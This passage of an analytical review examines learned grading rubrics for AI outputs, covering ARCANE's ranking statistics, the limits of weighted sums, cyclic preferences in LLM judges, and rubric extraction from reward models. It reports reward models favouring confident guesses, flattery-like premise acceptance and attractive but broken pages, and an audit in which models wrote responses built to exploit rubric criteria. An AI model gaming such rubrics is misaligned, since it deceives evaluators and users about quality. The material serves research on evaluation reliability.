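where u₁ is the true utility of the output that the learned rubric ranks highest, u₂ that of the next, and so on. The top output counts in full, the next counts for 63 per cent and the last for 32 per cent. Dividing this sum by the sum for the correct order gives NDCG, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

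The three warehouse reports show that NDCG can be high even when a verifier ranks the wrong report first. The client gave A 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.30, and the lenient verifier ranked them B, A, C. That order has a DCG of 1.568, compared with 1.586 for the correct order, so its NDCG is 0.99.

| Rubric | Mean NDCG@8 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained manager, no conversation | 0.7998 | 0.0807 |
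| Supervised | 0.8103 | 0.0881 |
| GSPO | 0.8722 | 0.0985 |

With 44 tasks, the standard error of each mean is between 0.012 and 0.015. Supervised training and the conversation with the stakeholder together added about 0.01, too little to distinguish from noise. GSPO added 0.06, about three times the standard error of the difference.

No system agreed perfectly with the gold rubric on the top three outputs. After GSPO, the share of the learned top three that also belonged to the gold top three rose by 8.3 per cent. Swaps among the leading outputs fell only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.13 per task. Masters and colleagues do not report how often the learned rubric ranked the single best output first, which matters most for best-of-N selection.

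The results also varied with the type of work:

| Type of work | NDCG@8 after GSPO | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Content and communication | 0.905 | +11.5% |
| Legal and compliance | 0.848 | +12.5% |
| Data analysis | 0.822 | +1.9% |
| Operations | 0.830 | −8.1% |

Masters and colleagues suggest that reinforcement helps most when quality has many aspects and is hard to specify in advance. The shared verifier is another possible explanation. Under both rubrics, a language model has to judge criteria for tone and style, so that model's biases affect writing tasks more than calculations. The groups are also small, with 44 tasks split among at least four, and the paper gives no margins of error for individual groups.

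### The missing chance level

An NDCG of 0.87 can be no better than chance, because even a random order scores well above zero. Suppose a pool has eight outputs with true utilities from 0.9 down to 0.2 in steps of 0.1. The correct order has a DCG of 2.512. In a random order, each position has an expected utility of 0.55, the pool's average. The position weights add up to 3.953, so the expected DCG is 0.55 × 3.953 = 2.174. Dividing by 2.512 gives an expected NDCG of 0.87. Even the exact reverse of the correct order has an NDCG of 0.73.

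In this pool, GSPO's score would be almost exactly what random ordering achieves. The same may be true of the actual pools, depending on their utilities, but Masters and colleagues do not give a chance level. Their lower comparison is the untrained manager's rubric, which might rank outputs better or worse than random ordering.

Researchers in other fields have dealt with this problem. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022), a paper on search engines, uses the expected score of a random ranking as a more realistic lower bound than zero. *Compound virtual screening by learning-to-rank with gradient boosting decision tree* (2022), which is about finding promising drug compounds, uses a corrected score that can be written as

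(NDCG − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score averages 0 for random orders and is 1 for a perfect order. In the pool above, an NDCG of 0.8722 gives a corrected score of about 0.05.

ARCANE's mean utilities make its NDCG figures harder to interpret. A single output under the GSPO rubric had a mean utility of 0.62, and the one chosen from eight had a mean of 0.74. If the utilities in a typical pool of eight fell in equal steps from 0.76 to 0.48, their average would be 0.62 and the best would be close to 0.74. A random order would then have an NDCG of about 0.95, and a reversed order about 0.90. The reported NDCG of 0.8722 is lower than both, but a rubric that ranked outputs that badly could not have raised mean utility by 0.12 through selection. The real pools probably varied far more, perhaps because some outputs failed almost completely, or else the two sets of figures may not rest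 on the same calculation. Checking this would require the utilities of the individual outputs.

The three NDCG figures also aren't directly comparable, because each system ranked outputs that its own workers had written under its own rubric. If one rubric leads to outputs of more even quality, its NDCG will tend to be higher even when it ranks no better. Random ordering scores 0.87 in the pool that runs from 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.95 in the narrower one, a larger difference than GSPO's lead of 0.06 over the supervised rubric. Raising every output's utility by the same amount also raises the score for random ordering, and GSPO's outputs were slightly better on average. GSPO's lead may reflect better ranking, a different pool or both.

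### A more decisive test

A better experiment would have every rubric score the same outputs, as two later studies of learned rubrics do. *GenRubric* (2026) compares the rankings from generated and expert rubrics on 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. It reports pairwise accuracy and how often the generated rubric's top answer is also a top answer for the expert rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) scores the same answers with both kinds of rubric, and also tests its generated rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference.

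For ARCANE, workers who had read none of the rubrics could write one shared pool of outputs for each task. A second pool, written under the learned rubric, would show whether the rubric still ranks well once workers have tried to satisfy it. For every pool, the researchers would report the average utility, the utility of the chosen output and that of the best one available, which together show how much of the possible gain was achieved by using the rubric. They would also report NDCG with its chance level, pairwise accuracy and how often the rubric ranks the best output first. GPT-4.1 would also choose from the same pools without a rubric, to separate the value of the criteria from that of the judge. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

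The test would also need experts to judge the outputs. Comparing every pair among eight outputs on 44 tasks would take 1,232 comparisons, or more than 1,200 hours at GDPval's pace. In a smaller test, experts could compare the output chosen using the learned rubric with a random output from the same pool, and then with the output chosen using the gold rubric. With one expert per comparison, that is 88 comparisons, or roughly 100 hours of work. The first comparison would show whether people prefer outputs chosen using the learned rubric to random ones, and the second whether they like those chosen using the gold rubric any better. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so several experts should judge each pair, and even outputs chosen using an excellent rubric would not win every comparison.

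## Weighted checklists: which preferences they can and cannot represent

Better training or a better verifier can make a rubric's ranking match the stakeholder's only if some set of weights produces the right ranking. For some ordinary preferences, no such weights exist, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to move customers' addresses to a new table. The job requires changing both the database and the code that reads it. If the model makes both changes, the system runs faster. If it makes neither, the system runs as before. If it makes only one, the code looks for the addresses in the wrong place and the system breaks. The developer therefore ranks both changes first, neither second, and either change alone last.

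A rubric has one yes-or-no criterion for each of two changes, with weights d and c. An output with both changes scores d + c, one with neither scores 0, and one with a single change scores that change's weight, d or c.

- To rank neither above each single change, the rubric needs d < 0 and c < 0, so d + c < 0.
- To rank both above neither, it needs d + c > 0.

No weights satisfy both lines. In ARCANE, where weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, at least one of the broken systems would outscore the old working one.

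Replacing "the code change is present" with a combined criterion, "the code matches the database", repairs the rubric. The new criterion holds when the model has made both changes or neither. If it has a weight of 0.6 and "the database change is present" has a weight of 0.4, an output with both changes scores 1, one with neither scores 0.6, one with only the database change scores 0.4, and one with only the code change scores 0.

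This rubric is no longer than the old one, but writing it required knowing which combination mattered. Ten yes-or-no criteria have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A rubric with a separate weight for every combination, negative weights included, could reproduce any ranking of the 1,024 possible results, but it would be too long for anyone to read. Most stakeholders care about only a few combinations, but they may not think to mention them because they seem obvious. For example, a developer who asks for two changes takes it for granted that one without the other is useless.

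*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles such links with a graph of the dependencies among a task's criteria. The method adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on before adding up the weighted scores. In the database case, withholding credit for an orphaned code change would give the broken system the same score as the old one. Ranking the broken system lower also requires a penalty, which the method allows through negative weights.

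### When a sum is enough

The general condition for graded criteria is preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if the stakeholder's ranking of outputs that differ only on that group doesn't depend on the levels they share on the other criteria. Debreu used this condition in a 1960 theorem, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a practical tool for decision analysts in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

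Suppose a client is comparing two warehouse reports. The first scores 0.9 for its costs and 0.5 for its sources, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.9. If both reports recommend an option, the client means to act on the figures and prefers the first report, which scores higher on costs. If neither recommends anything, the client will pass the report to a colleague who will redo the sums, and prefers the second, which scores higher on sources. A weighted sum cannot represent both preferences, because the shared recommendation adds the same amount to each score and leaves their order unchanged.

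Debreu's theorem says that if at least three criteria matter, preferences are continuous and every group of criteria is independent of the rest, then some score of the form

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

ranks outputs as the stakeholder does, where x₁ is the level of the first criterion and so on. With only two criteria, independence is not enough. Suppose costs and sources can each be poor, fair or good. The client prefers poor costs with fair sources to fair costs with poor sources, and also prefers fair costs with good sources to good costs with fair sources. Adding the two inequalities shows that any score of this form must put poor costs with good sources above good costs with poor sources. A client who will forgive anything in a report with good costs would disagree.

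The functions in the theorem can be curves, but a rubric multiplies each verifier's judgment by a fixed weight, so going from 0 to 0.5 on costs adds as much to the score as going from 0.5 to 1. For a client who cannot use half-correct costs, the first step is worth almost nothing. The developer can correct this fairly easily by rescaling the verifier's judgments, without changing the rest of the rubric.

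In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found the exact condition under which a person's judgments about which events are more likely could come from numerical probabilities. The same condition determines when a ranking of outputs on yes-or-no criteria could come from a weighted checklist, since an output corresponds to the set of criteria it meets, and weights add up as probabilities do.

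The simplest version of their condition is that adding the same criterion to two reports never reverses a preference between them. This suffices for up to four criteria, provided that the client can rank every combination and no criterion makes a report worse. With five it doesn't. Consider a client with these four preferences over reports, described by the criteria they meet:

| The client prefers a report that meets | to a report that meets |
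|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 1, 3 and 4 |

These four preferences look reasonable, and the client could rank all 32 combinations in a way that includes them and passes the simple test. But criteria 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice in each column, and criteria 2 and 5 each appear once in each. The four scores on the left therefore have the same total as the four on the right, whatever the weights, so the left score cannot be higher in every row.

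Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that suitable weights exist unless the criteria cancel out like this in some list of the client's preferences. In the database example, two preferences are enough to rule out any weights. The client prefers making no change to making only the code change, but prefers making both changes to making only the database change. Each change appears once among the preferred options and once among the rejected ones, so the weights cancel.

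A developer can run the test with a standard linear-programming solver instead of searching for such lists by hand. Each stated preference is a linear inequality in the weights, and the solver will either find weights that satisfy them all or prove that none exist.

### Criteria that an output must meet

Many stakeholders have requirements that no amount of other merit can make up for. Under the client's weights of 0.4 for costs, 0.3 for a recommendation, 0.2 for sources and 0.1 for length, a report that has the wrong total but meets every other requirement scores 0.6, higher than the 0.4 for a report that only gets the total right.

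Suppose the weights sum to 1 and each criterion is scored from 0 to 1. For every output with correct costs to rank above every output with incorrect ones, the weight on costs must exceed 0.5, so that it outweighs all the other criteria together. If the verifier gives 0.8 to correct costs and 0.3 to incorrect ones, the weight must exceed two thirds. The other criteria then have little influence, and a small variation in the verifier's score for costs can cancel a real difference in sourcing.

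Having several essential criteria leaves even less weight for the optional ones. If there are three, and a report that meets only those three must beat any report that misses one, then each of the three must outweigh all the optional criteria combined. The optional criteria therefore get less than a quarter of the total weight. If missing any one of the three makes a report worthless, no set of weights can represent that preference. A report that meets one essential criterion would have to score the same as a report that meets none, so each essential criterion would need a weight of zero, and meeting all three would add nothing to the score.

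Some rubric designs define certain criteria as indispensable but don't enforce this in the arithmetic. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the instructions to the model that writes the rubric define an "Essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But each criterion in the finished rubric has only a title, a description and a weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much a weighted sum lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. The researchers took a model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and recorded the change in score. They compared the weighted sum with a version that grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care,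 that voids the group's credit.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each score by about one point. By that standard, an answer scored with the weighted sum could lose its most important advice without a meaningful drop in score, and could gain seven points by adding a name. Grouping removed the reward for the name but penalized deletion of the key advice no more than the sum did, probably because a model that already fails most groups has few points left to lose. Even ProRubric penalized the deletion only slightly.

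### Vetoes, curves and interactions

A veto is the most direct way to enforce an essential criterion. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by 0 or 1 for each hard constraint, so one violation makes the total zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions about images, where a confirmed "pitfall" cancels credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. With a veto on costs, the polished report with the wrong total scores 0, and the plain one still scores 0.4.

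Vetoes also have drawbacks. All the outputs that fail get the same score, so if every warehouse report in a pool has some error in its costs, the client cannot tell from the scores which report comes closest to passing. Mistakes by the verifier also matter more. If a group has six criteria and the verifier correctly passes each one 95 per cent of the time, independently, a perfect report passes the whole group only 74 per cent of the time. A criterion wrongly marked as essential does even more damage. The rubric-writing instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) guard against this by requiring the reference answer to satisfy every essential item and counting any failure as an error in the rubric.

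*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes a system with more than 10,000 rubrics that departs from the plain sum in several ways. It uses vetoes for critical criteria, such as one that detects attempts to game the score. It also uses saturation, so that improvement on a criterion counts for less beyond some threshold, and adds terms for pairs of criteria that help or hinder each other. The system also stretches the differences between scores at the top of the scale.

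Only some of these devices widen the range of preferences a rubric can represent. Saturation changes the curve for a single criterion, so the score keeps Debreu's additive form and still cannot represent the preferences of the client who changes their mind when the recommendation is missing. Stretching the top of the scale changes no rankings if it applies to the total score, though it can affect training. A term for a pair of criteria breaks the additive form, and it could repair the database rubric by penalising one change made without the other.

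### How much a plain sum loses

Another option is to drop the sum and learn from data how the criteria combine. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that the overall judgment never falls when one criterion improves and the others stay the same. This allows thresholds, vetoes and most interactions. The database example as first written violates the assumption, because adding the code change without the database change makes the system worse. The assumption holds again if the criteria are rewritten as "the code matches the database" and "the database change is present".

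They prove that with two or more criteria, each with three or more levels, every additive score misorders at least a fixed share of all pairs for some preferences that satisfy this assumption. This holds even if each criterion has its own curve, and the share doesn't shrink as criteria or levels are added. The result concerns the worst case, and the proof deliberately constructs preferences that additive scores misorder.

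Actual preferences are often non-additive too, though the loss from treating them as additive may be smaller. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should have priority for a kidney transplant, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Their method fits the most flexible function that satisfies the assumption, penalises departures from a linear model, and uses held-out data to choose the size of the penalty. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, its reducible error (the part a better model could remove) was up to 69 per cent lower than that of a linear fit, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

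The method also needs a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow 1,024 combinations, and the assumption ranks two outputs only when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Peer review and hotel sites provide thousands of ratings on the same few criteria, but a client who discusses a single report with ARCANE's manager makes only a handful of remarks, on criteria that may never be used again. That is too little data to fit much more than a weighted sum.

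*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is the classic defence of simple sums. An improper model uses weights that do not come from a statistical fit, such as equal weights or even random ones with the right sign. On tasks such as predicting how graduate students would do, Dawes found that these models often predicted better than experts who weighed the same information in their heads. He argued that people are good at picking out what matters and which direction is better, but poor at combining the information consistently.

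The exact weights may hardly matter when the criteria are positively correlated. Suppose the client's four criteria vary equally across reports and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, because careful authors tend to do everything well. Scores with the client's weights then have a correlation of 0.98 with scores that weight all four equally. That correlation falls to 0.91 if the criteria are uncorrelated, and to 0.79 if each pair has a correlation of −0.2, so that reports that score higher on one criterion tend to score lower on another.

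Dawes's defence applies when a higher score on any criterion is better regardless of the others, when the criteria tend to rise together, and when the aim is to predict well on average. A rubric for ordinary essays or reports may satisfy all three conditions. The database job violates the first. The second can fail in a pool of strong reports, since such reports tend to differ by trading one merit for another. Dawes's models competed with experts at predicting external outcomes, such as a student's later performance. A learned rubric has to match the stakeholder's own judgment, so it cannot improve on their considered view, although it may come closer to that view than a hurried ranking would.

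### Preferences that go in circles

All of this assumes that the stakeholder has a utility function. A client who prefers report A to B, B to C, and C to A has none, and any score will misrank or tie at least one of the three pairs. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a series of gambles to produce such cycles, each offering a slightly better chance of winning a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants consistently chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last.

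Language models that judge outputs in pairs also produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This matters when developers use their verdicts as training labels or as the reference ranking. Choosing each winner by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions when it compared the answers of three systems, with the highest rate when the systems were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates on long answers to questions of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

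Even when cycles are rare among triples, many candidate pools can contain one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four small or older models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic. But eight summaries form 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When Llama-3.1-70B judged fluency, two thirds of the documents had at least one.

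Newer judges may do better, though *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that consistency does not rise steadily with a judge's capability. The same work traced 85 to 90 per cent of violations to ties. A judge might call A and B equal and B and C equal, yet prefer A to C, because two differences too small for it to detect can add up to one it can detect. A score can represent that preference fairly well by placing the three close together. Other cycles may reflect a real conflict between merits. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) acknowledges this for answers that excel in different respects, such as accuracy and creativity.

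Averaging over many cases can reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 systems when they averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to rank systems, but it doesn't help a client choosing among eight reports for a single task.

A rubric never produces a cycle, because it gives each output a single number, but this consistency is not evidence that its ranking is right. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a method that puts the candidates in random order and bases every comparison on that order is also perfectly transitive. They had three models compare people in need of emergency housing or hospital care. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's final rankings varied least between runs.

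When the comparisons contain a cycle, a fitted score has to contradict some of them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. With unequal margins, its scores are a compromise, which can misrepresent preferences even when the majorities form no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the model can fit a set of choice probabilities exactly only if their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's probability to the alternative's) add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

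In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. People choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent, perhaps because C's faults are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Scores could fit these perfectly only if A's lead over C equalled A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 2.4, but it is only 0.4. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and zero for C. These scores rank B first, even though the majority chose the better output in every pair. More votes would not help, because the fit already uses the exact probabilities.

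Xing also looked for loops in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, the part of the pattern that no single score can represent was 4.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The votes pool many people and many questions, so they don't show that any individual voter had circular preferences. Ignoring the loops lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote.

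## ARGO: rubrics learned from a reward model, and how agreement is measured

ARGO, a method from OpenAI, learns its rubrics from a reward model already trained on human preferences, whereas ARCANE learns them from conversations with a stakeholder. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe ARGO in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They want to find out what the reward model rewards. Such a model may have been trained on millions of human judgments, and it may have learned to reward flattery or a certain style without anyone being able to tell from its weights. A rubric that reproduces the model's preferences in ordinary language would let developers inspect them.

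### How ARGO finds a rubric

The reward model compares two answers to a prompt and gives a probability that the first is better. A second model, the judge, reads the same two answers along with a candidate rubric and gives its own probability. The judge never changes. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises the average, over many pairs, of

KL( P_reward model(y₁ over y₂) , P_judge(y₁ over y₂, given the rubric) )

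The KL divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reward model gives report A an 80 per cent chance of beating report B, and the judge gives it 60 per cent. They agree on the winner, but the pair still adds 0.092 to the average. If the reward model gives 55 per cent and the judge 45 per cent on a closer pair, they disagree on the winner, but the pair adds only 0.020. Because the objective measures how closely the strengths of preference match, a rubric can do better on it and still put more pairs in the wrong order.

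ARGO uses reinforcement learning for the search and repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, usually with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is its average agreement with the reward model.
3. An update makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high scorers.
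4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to reflect what worked.

ARCANE's manager writes a new rubric for every task, whereas ARGO produces one for a whole domain. Sodhi and colleagues warn that a single rubric may be too coarse for a domain that includes both sales reports and legal documents.

They applied the method to reward models for two groups of people. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consists of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. For both groups, the top rubrics agreed more closely with the reward model on held-out pairs as training went on.

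Population B's rubrics also changed in form. In the first 200 steps, many had gates, which were rules that capped the score if an answer had a serious fault. One gate limited the overall score to 4 if an answer ignored a literal instruction about format or language. Rubrics from the next 400 steps gave each category a percentage weight. After step 600, most gates and weights disappeared, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues report that the early gates were easy to misapply and that the simpler rubrics generalised better.

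The experts may still have had absolute requirements despite this drift. A judge that combines criteria freely can still treat an invented source as disqualifying, which a weighted sum does poorly. But readers can no longer recompute a score from the rubric, because the trade-offs between criteria are again hidden inside a model.

### What the 76 per cent refers to

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76 per cent accurate, compared with about 64 per cent for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices.

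They do not say which labels they used to test the two sets of rubrics. In their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, the rubrics trained on users' choices were tested on a different kind of label from the one they were trained on, so some gap was to be expected. If they tested both sets on users' choices, the result is more impressive, because the rubrics learned from the reward model would have predicted those choices better than the rubrics trained on them. If they tested each set on the kind of label it was trained on, noise in the users' choices could explain the lower figure by itself, since rubrics can't predict careless clicks.

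Agreement with a reward model can also be a poor guide to agreement with users. Suppose a rubric agrees with the reward model on 76 per cent of pairs, and the reward model agrees with users on 75 per cent. If the two kinds of disagreement never occur on the same pair, the rubric agrees with users on 51 per cent of pairs. If they overlap as much as possible, it agrees with users on 99 per cent, because it departs from the reward model almost exactly where the reward model disagrees with users. If they are independent, the figure is 63 per cent.

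### Faithful to the source or to the stakeholder

A rubric is faithful to its source, or to the stakeholder, if it ranks outputs the same way they do. ARGO's objective measures only faithfulness to the source, and its results show how much the two kinds of faithfulness can differ.

A top rubric for Population A gives high weight to usable content, such as code, names and steps, "even if [it has] minor inaccuracies". Accuracy is fourth in its list of eight categories. According to the rubric, the reward model tends to favour answers that accept the user's premise and penalise answers that refuse to guess. Population B's rubric gives more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly. It penalises invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email, and ranks a well-aimed question above a half-answer based on a guess.

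Suppose a user asks why a law failed when it actually passed. Population A's rubric would tend to favour a confident explanation, while Population B's would tend to favour a correction. Each rubric might copy its own reward model perfectly, but they could not both match the same stakeholder's preferences. Some of this difference may arise because the two populations also saw different prompts and answers.

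Another reward model learned to score the appearance of web pages from raters' comparisons. It preferred a page with a stronger layout even though the page's buttons were broken. The rubric that ARGO extracted puts the most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on usability. The raters may have judged appearance well, but a website's owner also needs the buttons to work.

The more accurately ARGO's rubric captures the reward model's preferences, the more of these faults it will contain. This helps a developer who wants to find them. After seeing the web-page rubric, Sodhi and colleagues proposed adding a separate reward signal for whether pages function. But a developer who used the same rubric to choose pages for a client would get attractive pages with broken buttons.

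Sodhi and colleagues doubt that such a rubric can be reliably fixed by deleting the offending words and training a model on the edited version. They call for experiments that edit a rubric, train on it and measure how the trained model's behaviour changes. One reason for doubt is that the judge may score confident, concrete answers higher even when the rubric doesn't tell it to. Removing "even if minor inaccuracies" would also leave in place the criterion that rewards concrete answers.

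ARGO scores each rubric as a whole, so a criterion can stay in a rubric without affecting any verdict. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for individual criteria. Coverage is the share of pairs on which a criterion favours one answer, precision is how often it is right on those pairs, and contribution is how much accuracy the rubric loses without it. Until someone has tested a criterion in an ARGO rubric with these measures, it is best treated as a hypothesis about the reward model.

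### Ranking and calibration

A rubric can also be learned from actual results, without a reward model. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do this with RubricForge in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out customer-service and online shopping tasks, and software checked the outcomes. The same model then judged records of its own work. RubricForge started from a generic rubric, collected the cases the model misjudged with it, and had the rubric revised to get them right. It kept the revision that did best on a separate set of tasks.

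The shopping benchmark, WebShop, grades each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request. Quinn and colleagues compared the rubrics' scores with these grades on 56 runs:

| Rubric | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.370 | 0.288 |
| Learned | 0.410 | 0.336 |

The learned rubric ranked the runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true grades, partly because it often gave decisive scores such as 0.2 and 1. The strict and lenient verifiers of the warehouse reports differed in the same way.

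The gap in error is statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but Quinn and colleagues report no test for the gap in correlation. With 56 runs, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so a lead of 0.04 could easily be noise, even allowing for both rubrics having scored the same runs.

On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, each run either succeeds or fails. The learned rubric passed 6 of the 52 failed runs, and the generic rubric passed 9. Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many, though it is a third fewer. The learned rubric was 77.4 per cent accurate overall and the generic one 72.6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both were less accurate than a judge that marked every run as a failure, which would have scored 83.9 per cent.

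The same experiment tests ranking directly using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It was 0.485 for the learned rubric and 0.500 for the generic one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Neither rubric's scores separated better runs from worse ones, which an accuracy of 77.4 per cent does not show.

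Quinn and colleagues also removed the learned rubric's five criteria one at a time. Removing any one of three criteria, including the one for clear communication, did not change the accuracy or the rate of false passes. By Xie and colleagues' measure, those three criteria contributed nothing on this test.

### How much the rubric adds

*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judge with and without a rubric, which ARCANE's experiment did not do. The study was done at Tencent on the company's Yuanbao search engine, which retrieves a set of documents for each query that a language model then uses to write an answer. People chose the better document set in each of 2,000 pairs. A model then scored both sets, with and without a rubric written for the query.

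| Setting | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| All criteria weighted equally | 79.0% |
| One model writes the rubric instead of three | 77.7% |
| No detailed criteria drawn from the retrieved documents | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |

The rubric added 10.6 points. Its exact weights hardly mattered, as Dawes would have predicted, and removing them lost only 0.3 points, or six pairs. Negative criteria, which deduct points for defects, mattered most. The detailed criteria, which came from 15 documents that the search engine had retrieved for the query, also made a large difference. A rubric seems to rank candidates better when its author has seen what they look like.

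Other rubrics can make a judge worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two models write rubrics and used them on 300 difficult pairs in which the worse answer was more polished. GPT-5 rated each rubric on how well it captured the prompt's intent and how well it separated the better answer from the worse.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
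| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average the rubrics made little difference, because large gains and large losses offset each other. With a bad rubric, both judges did worse than chance. GPT-5's ratings of the rubrics took into account which answer was better, so part of the gap between good and bad rubrics follows from how the experiment defined them. Still, a judge will evidently follow a misleading rubric even when it would have chosen the better answer without one.

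Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore those it labelled misleading. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.3 per cent for a similarly trained judge without rubrics. Tulu3-8B improved by less than one percentage point.

A learned rubric should also beat one written quickly by hand. Xie and colleagues learned their rubric, Auto-Rubric, from only 70 preference pairs, and it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark from 74.4 to 80.9 per cent. A hand-written prompt adapted from another benchmark reached 78.9 per cent, so it achieved about 70 per cent of that gain without learning from preferences.

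### Agreement and exploitation

All these figures describe ordinary outputs, not ones written to exploit the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Amazon, also tested rubrics from six methods on deliberate attempts to exploit them. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which could not see the scores, decided which were exploits. The fool rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and were confirmed as exploits.

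Agreement between judges predicted the fool rate poorly. The audit measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |

Inverse CAI's judges agreed far more than Auto-Rubric's, but attacks on its criteria succeeded much more often. If a criterion rewards a confident tone, three judges can all recognise the tone and give a high score to the same wrong answer. High agreement can also occur with a fairly low fool rate, as it did for AgentEval, which had the highest agreement. The fool rates are approximate because they rely on a model to confirm exploits, and a majority of three people agreed with it in only 72.7 per cent of the cases it flagged.

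Roy and colleagues also developed their own rubric and repaired it in two ways. One repair kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This raised the judges' accuracy on held-out preferences from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. One of those datasets, UltraFeedback, contains scores from GPT-4, so these averages partly measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. The smallest judge did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

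The other repair rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. The fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, while pairwise accuracy barely changed, from 65.0 to 64.9 per cent. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the rewritten rubric. This matters most when the models writing the outputs can read the rubric, as ARCANE's workers can, or train on its score.

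### What 75 per cent accuracy means for choosing an output

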